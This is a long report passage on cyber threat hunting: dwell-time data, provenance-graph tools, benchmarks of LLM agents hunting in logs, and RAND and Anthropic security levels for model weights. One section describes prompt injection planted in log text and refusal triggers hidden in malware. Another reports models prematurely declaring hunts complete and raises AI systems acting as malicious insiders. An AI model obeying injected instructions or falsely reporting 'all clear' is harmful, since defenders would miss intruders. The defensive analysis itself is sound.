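Mandiant publishes the best-known figures on how long intruders stay hidden. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks it investigated in 2025. The 2024 figure for attackers who announced themselves is what remains after subtracting the other two figures from the total.

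| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 11 days | 14 days |
| Victim found the first evidence | 43% | 52% |
| Outsiders told the victim | 43% | 34% |
| Attackers told the victim | 14% | 14% |

The long-term change is much larger. Median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 by 2023, according to Fixed Intel. This drop is weak evidence for hunting, because a ransomware gang normally reveals itself by demanding money. In 44 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers.

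A change in the mix of cases can greatly change the median time intruders stay hidden, even if nobody gets better at finding spies. Suppose every spy stays hidden for 120 days and every ransomware gang reveals itself after five. If investigators handle 60 spies and 40 gangs one year, the median is 120 days. If they handle 40 spies and 60 gangs the next, the median falls to five.

The same effect can work in reverse. Between 2024 and 2025, espionage groups rose from 8 to 16 percent of the groups that Mandiant observed, while groups seeking money fell from 55 to 41 percent. The report says the longer median probably reflects the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean workers hired under false identities. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's own summary of the report, instead suggests that attackers have become better at evading defences. Both explanations may be true, but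 only the second would mean that defenders were doing worse against the same kind of attacker.

The median time from break-in to discovery for espionage alone, 122 days in 2025, is more useful to hunters of advanced persistent threats. Mandiant says a standard retention period for logs is 90 days. In more than half of the espionage cases, a victim that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the records of the break-in before anyone discovered it.

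The share of victims who found the first evidence themselves rose from half to about 60 percent, excluding cases that the attackers announced. More ransom notes cannot explain this rise, because the share of cases announced by attackers stayed the same. But the figure includes EDR alerts as well as hunts, so better alarms could account for the whole improvement.

Victims who find the evidence themselves also find it sooner. longform.social gives medians of nine days for those cases and 25 days for cases that outsiders reported. Looking harder might not save 16 days, though, because victims may find careless intruders quickly and miss the careful ones that outsiders later discover.

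All of these figures leave out intruders nobody has found, and they cover only victims who called Mandiant. An organisation whose alarms stopped an attack in the first hour had less reason to call. ThaiCERT's *Operation Highland Discovered* (2026) describes a spy group that stayed in some networks for up to ten years. Neither those years nor BRICKSTORM's 393 days counted towards any average until someone discovered the intrusions. CyberScoop reported that the researchers who uncovered BRICKSTORM did not know its full extent when the campaign became public.

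### The comparison nobody has made

A fair test would randomly assign half of a large group of similar organisations to receive regular hunts, then search all of them thoroughly at the end. No such trial has been published, and one would need to be large. Suppose 10 percent of organisations have a hidden intruder, alarms catch 20 percent of these intruders, and hunting independently catches 60 percent. During the trial, 2 percent of organisations with only alarms would find an intruder, compared with 6.8 percent of those with both alarms and hunts. Researchers would need about 280 organisations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A trial using planted attacks would need far fewer organisations, but it would test only the methods that the testers thought of.

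Published failures are also missing. The most informative would be hunts that found nothing even though an intruder, discovered later, was already in the network. Victims have little reason to publicise these cases, and companies that sell hunting have even less. CISA's report of a hunt that found no intruder is useful partly because few organisations publish such reports, but nobody has shown whether its result was right.

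There are also no public results from hunts at AI companies, and the known discoveries there came about in other ways. An automated monitor flagged the Hugging Face intrusion, a crash exposed the tampered LiteLLM packages, and outside information led to the discovery of Linwei Ding's uploads and the phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. Hunters at these companies may have found other intruders without disclosing it, so public information isn't enough to tell whether hunting works there.

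### Is the money better spent on prevention and logging?

The case against hunting is strong for an organisation that hasn't done the basics. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion was preventable. Microsoft had meant to retire the stolen key in March 2021, and other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The Board wanted cloud companies to provide basic audit logs at no extra charge. These logs would help every customer, including those that could never afford a hunting team. Kutscher of Mandiant says most successful intrusions still result from basic human and systemic failures, even though his company would benefit from selling more hunts.

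Hunting also acts late, when intruders may already have done harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation has a 10 percent chance of an intrusion each year and its alarms catch one in five, leaving an 8 percent chance of an undetected intrusion. A prevention project that halves the number of intrusions lowers that chance to 4 percent. A hunting team that finds 60 percent of the undetected intruders lowers it to 3.2 percent, but if half of those it finds have already taken what they wanted, the team prevents harm in only 2.4 percent of years, compared with 4 percent for the prevention project.

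But prevention works less well against the attackers whom hunters most want to find. Kutscher reports that, on average, attackers now begin exploiting a flaw about seven days before its fix is available, so quick updates cannot stop them all. At least one BRICKSTORM intrusion began with a zero-day. The State Department could not have prevented the theft of a key from Microsoft, however well it ran its own systems. If the same prevention project stopped only one in ten intrusions by a state group, it would lower the risk of an undetected one from 8 to 7.2 percent. Hunting would then prevent more harm than the project if it found more than 20 percent of the undetected intruders, still assuming that it found half of those 20 percent too late. Nobody knows whether hunters find that many when the intruder is a capable spy service.

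Logging competes less with hunting, because hunters can only search records that exist. A team that would find 60 percent of intruders with complete records might find 30 percent if half the machines kept none. Many companies lack complete records. In CyberScoop's *AI can help defenders stop nation-state threat actors at machine speed*, Alex Stamos of SentinelOne, which sells security software, says very few companies can follow an intruder across their cloud services and their own machines at the same time.

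Storing logs for longer also costs far less than paying a hunting team to search them. The hypothetical AI company's 4,000 machines were estimated earlier to produce 400 to 800 gigabytes of logs a day in total, so keeping 393 days of records would take roughly 160 to 310 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $3,000 to $6,000 a month, although collecting the logs and making them searchable would cost more.

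It therefore makes sense for a company to first inventory its machines, fix shared passwords and similar weaknesses, and keep at least a year of logs, including those from appliances. If it faces state attackers, it then has good reason to pay for hunts, starting with the appliances and management servers that EDR does not cover. It can plant test attacks to check whether the hunts find enough to justify their cost. A company that mainly faces ordinary criminals may get more from better alarms and faster containment, because a ransomware gang is likely to act before the next scheduled hunt.

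## How well can AI systems hunt?

AI systems can find an attack if someone gives them a detailed description of it, and the better language models can answer most questions about a known incident. They have done much worse when nobody tells them what to look for. In an April 2026 test of that kind, the best model found fewer than 4 percent of the malicious records. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the figure may be out of date.

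### Graphs of cause and effect

Automated hunting is older than language models. Much of the research uses provenance graphs, which show how events on a computer caused one another. Each node is a program, a file or a network connection, and each edge is a timestamped event that links two nodes, such as a program reading a file. For example, a command window might start an archiving program, which copies a password file into an archive that another program then sends to an outside address. Those events may be thousands of lines apart in a log, but they form one path in the graph, so software can follow the links a hunter would trace by hand.

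The main difficulty is that long-running programs connect to almost everything. The Windows program that displays folders may access thousands of files, so a search that follows all its edges will collect much of the machine's activity. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

### Matching a threat report to the graph

*Enabling Efficient Cyber Threat Hunting With Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Gao, Shao and colleagues, 2020) introduces ThreatRaptor, an early system that turns a written report about an attack into a search. It first temporarily replaces each file name and internet address with the word "something", because their dots and underscores confuse software made for ordinary prose. It then analyses each sentence's grammar to find which verb connects which two items. If the report says the attackers used an archiving program to read a password file, the system draws an edge labelled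 "read" between the program and the file. Finally, it numbers the edges in order and writes a query for that sequence of events, which an analyst can edit to suit the company's network.

The researchers tested ThreatRaptor by staging attacks on their own machines. Its F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most malicious events and raises few false alarms, was 98 percent. It took about half a second to turn a report into a query. But its queries rely on the file names and addresses in the report, which attackers can easily change, though a fuzzy search mode allows for some differences.

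*PROHUNTER* (Qiu, Lv and colleagues, March 2026) addresses this weakness. A network scan described in a report might appear in the log only as a command window opening. ProHunter therefore replaces the names in both the report and the log with 14 general types, such as "utility program" or "temporary file". It picks a starting node in the graph and follows the edges for two or three steps, using rules that favour suspicious flows of information. A neural network then scores how closely this piece of the graph resembles the pattern from the report, and the system raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

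Using general types also saves memory, so ProHunter can hold 90 days of records in at most 2.2 gigabytes. It can try every node in turn, so it doesn't need a suspicious starting point. In one test with 30,860 nodes, each node took 0.4 seconds on average, so trying them one at a time would take about three and a half hours.

The researchers tested ProHunter on logs from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which testers attacked computers whose logs also recorded ordinary work. Starting from traces named in the reports, ProHunter matched all 28 attacks and none of 85 harmless pieces of graph. In a harder test, where more than 99 percent of the pieces were harmless, it still found every attack, but it wrongly flagged 7 percent of the harmless pieces in logs from a network of 1,000 Windows machines. A stricter threshold cut the highest false-alarm rate to 1 percent, but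 ProHunter then missed one attack.

These results probably overstate how well the system would do in a real hunt. The patterns came from DARPA's own reports on the attacks in the logs, and the researchers corrected the patterns by hand. A real hunter would usually have a report about an intrusion at another company, where the attackers may have taken different steps. ProHunter also assumes that the logs are intact and that an attacker's core tactics match a published report. The second assumption would fail if a state group invented a new method.

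DARPA's labels are imperfect too. Qiu and colleagues found activity that looked malicious but was missing from the reports, and had to count it as noise. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that the recorded times of attacks were often wrong by several seconds. Some activity that DARPA labels harmless, such as switching off system integrity checks, would make many analysts suspicious.

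### Hunting without a lead

Language models could help where no report exists, because they have learned about many kinds of attack and do not need a pattern to match. Some systems combine the two approaches. Shahriar and colleagues describe ProvSEEK, in which a language model searches provenance graphs using a store of knowledge about threats.

The closest test to an open-ended hunt is *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026). The researchers gave each AI agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, made from recordings of real attack procedures with the times and names changed. The agent had to write its own queries, without hints, and submit the exact time of every malicious event. The researchers used Sigma detection rules to decide which events were malicious.

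In April 2026, researchers tested five models on 26 simulated campaigns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding an average of 3.8 percent of the malicious events. The pass mark was 50 percent on every ATT&CK tactic. Opus 4.6 reached it on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reached it on none.

Simbian, the security company behind the test, also ran it on 11 models with a limit of 50 queries per hunt. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that all 11 failed. Opus 4.6 again came first, finding 4.49 percent of the events for $17.98 per run. Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44 percent for $0.19. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* names no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so the results show little about later models.

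The share of events found understates how well the models would do in practice. Opus 4.6 had a coverage score of 46 percent in the same run, probably because a model can find a step of an attack without listing every log record the step left. A human hunter given one correct record from each step could trace the rest.

In another way, the test may overstate how well models hunt. If Sigma rules define the right answers, running those rules on the logs would in principle score 100 percent. The benchmark therefore measures whether models can rediscover what existing rules catch, but hunters most need help with attacks that no rule covers.

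Simbian says language models need additional software around them, and it sells that software. Ambuj Kumar, its chief executive and one of the benchmark's authors, told SecurityBrief US that the company had reached 95 percent accuracy on customers' networks with such software. That figure means little without more detail, because a program that calls every alert harmless would also be 95 percent accurate if 95 percent of alerts were harmless.

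There is other evidence that structure helps. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) introduces CyberTeam, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. It divides defensive work into 30 tasks, from identifying the attacker to planning a response, and gives models nine modules to complete them in a set order. Models did better with this workflow than when they reasoned freely. A set order suits tasks that people already understand, but it won't necessarily help a model notice something that nobody thought to include.

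### Investigating a lead

Investigating an alert is easier than hunting because the analyst already knows which machine and which minutes to examine. Anand and colleagues tested five models on this easier job in June 2026, using a benchmark called AuditBench. It has 51 scenarios, about half from their own machines and half from DARPA's logs. In most of the DARPA attack scenarios, the model received only the logs from the 20 seconds around the attack. The model had to decide whether the activity was malicious, or find a particular step, such as exfiltration.

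The table combines the results from both sets of logs, which the researchers had first converted to provenance graphs. Raw logs can be too long for a language model, and in one case the conversion reduced 1.2 million lines from five minutes of activity to about 5,200.

| Model | Attacks recognised | Harmless sections flagged | Exfiltration found | Lateral movement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 166 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 24 |
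| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 12 of 166 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 134 of 166 | 7 of 7 | 11 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 133 of 166 | 7 of 7 | 12 of 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 24 of 166 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 24 |

The two Gemini models recognised every attack but also flagged about 80 percent of the harmless sections, so their alarms were weak evidence of an attack. GPT-5 was much more useful for judging alerts, though it missed nearly all the lateral movement. The samples are small, so a model that catches 10 attacks out of 10 could still have a true success rate as low as 69 percent.

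All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. More specific instructions also helped. GPT-5 mini's F1 for finding persistence rose from 0.12 to 0.58 after the researchers explained the task more precisely and told it which harmless activity to ignore. They rewrote the instructions after seeing some of the models' mistakes in the test, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar logs.

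*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian et al., 2026) tested nine models in May, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The researchers selected the period of each known attack, plus an equal period before and after it, and asked the models to reconstruct what happened. A hunter in a real network would have no such window, so this test is also closer to investigation than to hunting.

The models did well on DARPA's simpler logs, where their precision (the share of flagged items that were malicious) averaged 89 percent. On the noisier logs from a later exercise, precision fell to 24 percent for one group of attacks and 7 percent for another. A model with high precision can also miss most malicious items. On one set of logs, everything GPT-4.1 flagged was malicious, but it scored only 0.25 on a measure that also counts missed items. Because it raised no false alarms and malicious items were rare, that score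 implies that it found only about 6 percent of them.

Sun and colleagues also give figures for Orthrus and Velox, two detectors that do not use language models. Orthrus had an average precision of 66 percent on the simpler logs and 43 percent on the noisier ones, while Velox fell from 85 to 12 percent. The comparison with language models is unfair because Orthrus and Velox first learned from attack-free records of the same machines and the language models did not. It still shows that noise is a problem for both kinds of system. Sun and colleagues concluded that current language models suit triage and investigation better than primary detection.

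### Answering questions about a known incident

Some benchmarks give the agent a more explicit lead by asking it questions. *ExCyTIn-Bench* has 7,542 questions, which an agent must answer by searching 57 tables of logs from a Microsoft cloud network. A question about which account the attacker used, for example, already reveals that there was an attacker and that they used an account.

Scores on such tests can be very high. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 31 questions from a public Splunk competition about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. The agents could search the logs and look up addresses online, and for 23 questions they also received answers from earlier in the investigation. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the points, at an average cost of about 31 cents a question.

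The competition dates from 2017, so the models may have learned some answers during training. To check, the researchers took away all the tools, including access to the logs.

| Model | Question alone | No tools, but given earlier answers | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
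| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |

Three of the five systems earned at least half the points without seeing any evidence. Fable 5's result is the most encouraging because most of its points depended on the logs, although it may also have been less likely to guess without them.

The same study compared investigations with attack puzzles, in which an agent has to break into a test system. Extra spending helped more with the puzzles. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76 percent of them with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86 percent with $2.10. On the investigations, its score rose only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent when the limit was raised from $2.10 to $4.20. Kassianik and colleagues think the agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had already missed the important record.

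Kumar told MSSP Alert that defence is harder than offence, but these results do not show whether that is true. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on the attack puzzles and lower on the investigations, and the two sets of tasks have no common scale of difficulty.

A model's scores can also change while its name stays the same. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer attack puzzles, and its score on them rose from 9 to 87 percent. Its investigation score fell from 91 to 79 percent. The researchers could not tell whether verification or something else caused the changes. A company that buys a hunting agent therefore needs to retest it periodically, even if the supplier has not announced a new version.

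### More recent tests and narrower jobs

*Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) reports an August test of 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cisco Talos, a security research group, asked each whether the same 80,054 log records came from a real network or a simulation. More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the answer, and sometimes lowered the score. Some combinations that typically scored well had occasional weak runs, and a weak run could miss an intruder.

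All the records were simulated, so a model that always answered "simulated" would have received a perfect score. The test is useful for comparing cost and consistency, but it cannot show how often a model would be suspicious of real records.

In November 2026, GreyNoise, a company that records attacks on internet-facing systems, launched an index of how well 46 models analyze attacks forensically and write detection rules for network traffic and files. Writing rules is a promising use of language models because people can run a rule on recorded data and count its mistakes before relying on it. GreyNoise scores the models' rules this way.

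*Sigma-Hunter* (2026) presents a language model specialised for hunting and developing detection rules, and Microsoft has released CTI-REALM, an open benchmark for agents that create rules from start to finish. Shahriar and colleagues describe a 2025 system that reads reports about cloud attacks, including the images, and drafts rules with 92 percent precision and 98 percent recall. A draft can accurately reflect a report and still raise hundreds of false alarms on a particular network, so it needs the same tests as a rule written by a person.

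### False alarms at scale

Because attacks are rare, false alarms are a problem for any detector, but language models also cost money for every line they read. Suppose the hypothetical company with 4,000 training machines had a model read everything. Anand and colleagues gave models data in sections of 400 graph edges, and their harmless recordings produced about four edges a second. If the training machines produced edges at the same rate, they would fill about 3.4 million sections a day. At GPT-5's false-alarm rate of 9 percent, about 300,000 of those sections would trigger false alarms. Each section is at least 100,000 tokens long, so at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the reading alone would cost about $340,000 a day.

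The same model could be a good assistant if ordinary detection rules chose what it read. Suppose the rules raise 200 alerts a day, one of them real. At the same rates, GPT-5 would flag the real alert and about 18 harmless ones for an analyst. At five minutes each, the analyst could check those in just over an hour and a half, compared with almost 17 hours for all 200.

Combining models might reduce false alarms further. In AuditBench, 350 distinct false alarms each came from only one or two of the five models, and 19 came from four or more. A company could require several models to agree, but it would have to check how many real attacks this rule discarded. Sun and colleagues tried a cheaper version, asking one model several times and taking the majority answer. Most of the benefit came from going from one answer to three. Asking a model to review its own work was less reliable, since it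 improved GPT-5.2's results but made Claude's worse overall.

### Invented evidence and false reassurance

A language model can describe a login that never happened or attach a real login to the wrong machine. Shahriar and colleagues cite a study of models used for threat intelligence that found contradictions and a tendency to drift from the original question.

In the 19 most common false alarms in AuditBench, the models mostly read too much into real records rather than inventing evidence. For example, they treated a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as a sign that someone was destroying security records. When the models correctly found an attack, their explanations averaged between 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5 across the four tasks. Another language model did the scoring, though its marks were usually within a point of those from two human reviewers.

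A company can guard against invented evidence by requiring an AI agent to cite the ID of every record it relies on, then having an ordinary program retrieve those records. If a record doesn't exist, the finding is rejected. This check cannot detect a poor interpretation of a real record, so catching those errors still requires judgement.

An unjustified "all clear" is harder to catch because there is no record to retrieve. Black Hat MEA reports that some models in Simbian's test stopped before using all their queries because they had concluded the hunt was complete. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises multiple-choice benchmarks for leaving out analysts' decisions about whether to stop, escalate or try another path.

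As with any hunt, a report of finding nothing is only as reliable as the search behind it, however confident the agent sounds. The agent's report should list the machines and dates it searched, the queries it ran, and any missing records. Analysts can also set the questions in advance and have the software that runs the agent keep it working until it has attempted them all. Planting imitation attacks would show how often the agent wrongly reports finding nothing.

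### Text that the attacker wrote

Logs contain text chosen by attackers, including file names, commands and the name a program gives when it contacts a website. An ordinary query treats this text as data, but a language model may follow an instruction hidden in it. An intruder could try to make the model ignore a machine or send data elsewhere.

In 18 of AuditBench's 19 most common false alarms, the models relied heavily on the names of programs, files or tasks. An intruder may therefore be able to mislead them just by giving malicious files dull names and harmless files alarming ones. AuditBench includes no attacks designed to deceive language models, so its scores may overstate how well models would detect an attacker who expects one to read the logs.

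Refusals are another weak point. Criminals have already put requests about weapons into malicious code, probably to make AI scanners stop reading. Even without such a trick, Fable 5 produced refusals in 5 of its 93 attempts at the Splunk questions. A company should treat material that triggers a refusal as unread and send it to another model or a person, because an attacker can easily hide if the software counts a refusal as a clean result.

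ProHunter's use of general types suggests one defence, because replacing names with types removes any instructions in the names. But it often removes useful evidence too. A company could have one model examine the types and another read the full text, then investigate when their results differ. Hunters can also search the logs for sentences that seem to address an AI system, since these rarely appear in ordinary file names.

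### Access inside an AI company

A hunting agent needs to read records from across the company, which may include customers' prompts, private details about staff, and passwords logged by mistake. If the agent can also run commands on every machine, an attacker who hijacks it gains control of them all. At an AI company, this would give the attacker a route to the model weights that crosses the boundaries between networks.

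Most hunting only requires reading logs, so the company can give the agent a copy of them and no access to the weights or the control plane. A separate program can accept a short list of requests from the agent, such as ending a login session, and refuse everything else. The agent's queries should go to a log that it can't edit, so human hunters can check whether it has begun to behave strangely.

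Agents' outside lookups should be limited too. Kassianik and colleagues' agents could search the web and check who had registered a domain. In a live investigation, looking up an attacker's domain may contact a server the attacker controls and reveal that someone has noticed the domain. The agent should use stored copies of such records where possible and ask a person before making a new lookup.

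An AI company also has to decide where the hunting model runs. If it runs on the same inference servers as the company's products, an intruder who controls those servers could alter its findings. If another company hosts it, that company receives sensitive logs. Running it on separate machines inside the company avoids both problems, but it costs more, and those machines need their own protection.

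### Should a person check the agent's work?

One reason for human review is the error rates. If the company let an agent isolate machines whenever it judged an alert to be real, 18 false alarms a day could each stop a training run for two hours, wasting about $2.3 million a day at the GPU price assumed earlier.

People can also find out things that are not in the logs. Anand and colleagues judged that four of the common false alarms would be hard to classify without outside information. An analyst can ask an engineer whether they meant to switch off an integrity check or were asleep when someone used their account to do it. If a finding points to an employee, a person should examine the original records before anyone makes an accusation, because a mistake would have serious consequences.

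The argument against waiting for a person to review the agent's recommendations is also strong. Attackers using AI agents have reached customer data within minutes, and an analyst may not open the alert until the attackers have finished. Reviewers also get tired, and someone who sees 18 harmless alerts for every real one may start agreeing with whatever the agent recommends. The review would then add delay without much protection.

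Whether an agent acts on its own or waits for approval can depend on how much harm a mistaken action would do. Ending a session or blocking a new outgoing connection is easy to reverse, so an agent could do either at once and tell an analyst afterwards. Eighteen such mistakes a day would annoy engineers but not stop the training run. Isolating a large group of machines, deleting files or evicting an intruder should normally wait for approval, unless a well-tested rule shows that a theft is under way.

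Analysts should also review some of the alerts that the agent dismissed, because it could have missed an intruder. If 2 percent of dismissals were wrong, analysts who checked 50 at random each week would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one mistake in the first week.

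## What does hunting add to resilience against state attackers?

Hunting gives a company a chance to find a state's intruders before they finish, and to evict those who would otherwise stay for years. It can't bring back a model they have already copied, so it protects weights best when combined with isolation, which means keeping the weights on machines with few or no outside connections. Isolation gives hunters more time to search because an intruder has to spend longer inside the company before reaching the weights.

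### What resilience means

NIST SP 800-160 volume 2 describes cyber resilience as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other trouble. Hunting contributes to each of these four goals.

| Goal | What hunting contributes | What hunting cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate: be ready for trouble | Finds missing records and weak accounts before an attacker uses them | Foresee a method that nobody has thought of |
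| Withstand: keep essential work going | Shows which machines the intruder has reached, so that work can move to others | Block an attack in progress |
| Recover: restore what the attack damaged | Finds the footholds that would let the intruder back into rebuilt machines | Take back copied data |
| Adapt: change as attackers and systems change | Turns a new attack method into a detection rule | Make the company fix the weaknesses it finds |

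The resilience goals address sabotage better than theft because they mostly concern an organisation's ability to keep working. If a spy copied a company's model weights, the company could keep serving customers without interruption and would look resilient, even though the asset it most wanted to protect had been stolen.

NIST also includes hunting in two sets of security requirements. Its general catalogue, SP 800-53, contains the RA-10 control mentioned earlier. SP 800-172 is for organisations that hold sensitive US government information and may face advanced persistent threats. Both require an organisation to search for signs of compromise and to detect, track and disrupt threats that have evaded its existing controls. Neither sets a minimum chance of finding an intruder, so a company could meet them with hunts that miss most intruders.

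### RAND's security levels

The RAND (2024) study that set out the five-level scale of attackers also describes a security level to match each one. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers. RAND defines Level 5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those powers' top-priority operations.

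For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures such a system would probably need. It offers these lists, which it based on interviews with more than 30 experts, as a guide rather than a formal standard. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 adds | Level 5 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Software looks for anomalies, and people check a sample of the traffic to and from the weights | An alert for any communication that doesn't match a known use; logs that hardware protects from editing | Nothing |
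| Searching for intruders | Frequent compromise assessments | Continuous assessment of every device with access | Nothing |
| Traps | Decoys, such as fake weights on a poorly secured server | Heavily monitored decoys, and monitoring systems that most staff cannot see | Nothing |
| Insiders | Screening every six months for staff with access to sensitive systems | Some monitoring of staff with direct access, occasional integrity tests | Supervision of everyone who enters |
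| Red teams | Elite outsiders with employee credentials and the source code | Outsiders with experience of foreign intelligence services; software that keeps trying to send data out | A proactive search for unknown flaws |
| Isolation | A few storage locations and restricted ways to use the weights | Physically separate storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | A network with no outside connection, except for models in production |

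None of the lists includes "threat hunting" by name. The closest item is the compromise assessment, a search for evidence that someone has already broken in. Level 3 also includes hunting indirectly, because RAND calls for the US Defense Department's strictest cybersecurity requirements for contractors. The department was still writing those requirements at the time, but the finished version includes the hunting requirement from SP 800-172.

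Level 4 would make a hunter's work much easier. On an ordinary cluster, an unusual connection may just be a researcher trying something new. At level 4, the weight store communicates in only a few well-understood ways, so staff have to explain every exception and either add it to the permitted list or treat it as a breach. Researchers also lose much of their freedom to experiment under these restrictions.

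Staffing also rises steeply. At level 3, RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of the company's headcount if that is more, including at least one person with direct experience of state-level attackers. At level 4, it suggests about 100 people, at least ten of them with such experience.

Some of the most useful evidence about insiders comes from colleagues rather than logs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A hunting team therefore needs to give staff a way to report concerns and to use those reports as starting points for searches.

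Level 5 relies on isolation and adds no new monitoring. Except when the weights themselves are being moved, at most 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in any form, and several people must review and approve each release. At that rate, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take 40 months. If a thief could compress them by a factor of 16 to 100, as the experiments described earlier suggest, it would take between 12 days and two and a half months, so the reviewers matter as much as the limit. Hunters would still have work inside the isolated network, since level 5 includes the monitoring from level 4.

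The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed strongly about levels 4 and 5. Some thought that the measures in level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. Many considered decoys ineffective, and the experts disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data work. They agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which ones provide most of the protection. The lists are therefore weak evidence about how much protection comes from detection and how much from isolation.

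### Secrets too small to measure

Limits on outgoing data help protect model weights because the weights are large, but some of an AI company's most valuable information takes up very little space. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who stole a year's worth of these improvements could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power.

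A secret might take up only 200 lines of code, or about 8 kilobytes. A 2-terabyte model is 250 million times larger, so a running total of network traffic would not reveal the secret's theft. The secret might not even cross the network, since an engineer could describe it over dinner or a visitor could read it from a screen.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such secrets. The experts they consulted thought that attackers at every level, including amateurs, could easily exploit people and careless procedures. Employees who talk too freely in conversations or conference presentations are a major risk, and hunters have no logs of these disclosures to search.

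The report's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know a whole secret. This limits what one person can give away and makes hunting more precise. Suppose 2,000 employees can open a research document, and 3 percent of them open it for the first time in a given week. Hunters would have 60 people to check. If only 40 employees could open it, they would have about one at the same rate. Hunters could also investigate refused attempts by everyone else.

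Compartmentalisation also slows research. At the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research secrets only at level 2. But it could not treat the two as entirely separate, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

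### Work towards level 5

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unachievable. Companies would first have to develop several of the measures and would probably need help from national security agencies. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. Thiergart said in May 2025 that the group wants US AI companies to have the option of adopting level 5 within three years.

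At the time, Thiergart estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of level 4. The estimate was informal, and companies have had a year and a half since then to improve.

Two of the unsolved problems Thiergart listed matter to hunters. One is whether a company could serve a model to customers under level 5. If it couldn't, the copies of the weights on inference servers would stay outside the strictest protection, and hunters would have to concentrate on those servers. The other is how to monitor AI systems that behave like malicious insiders. Isolation alone reveals little about such a system's behaviour, because it is already inside the isolated network and has legitimate access to much of it.

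### Which attackers Anthropic's commitments cover

Anthropic offers a detailed public example of how an AI company decides which attackers to defend against. In 2025 it activated ASL-3, a set of protections with more than 100 security controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard was and was not meant to stop.

| Covered | Excluded |
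|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new methods or by recruiting an insider |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten other groups with a state's resources or backing |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |
| Employees without access to the systems that process weights | Employees who have such access, or can request it temporarily |

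Anthropic excluded the most capable groups because it expected its tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. The exclusion of insiders is harder to accept, because employees with approved access to systems that process the weights are among the people best placed to copy them. Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 14, 2025, when it widened the exclusion shortly before activating the standard.

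An attacker outside a security standard's scope may still trigger its detection measures. The 2025 policy called for log management, monitoring and traps for intruders. Anthropic's non-binding plans from October 2024 included decoy model weights, manual checks on access to the real weights, and an in-house team with expertise in defending against advanced persistent threats. A spy who opened the decoy weights would trigger the same alert as a criminal, although a careful spy is more likely to recognise a decoy.

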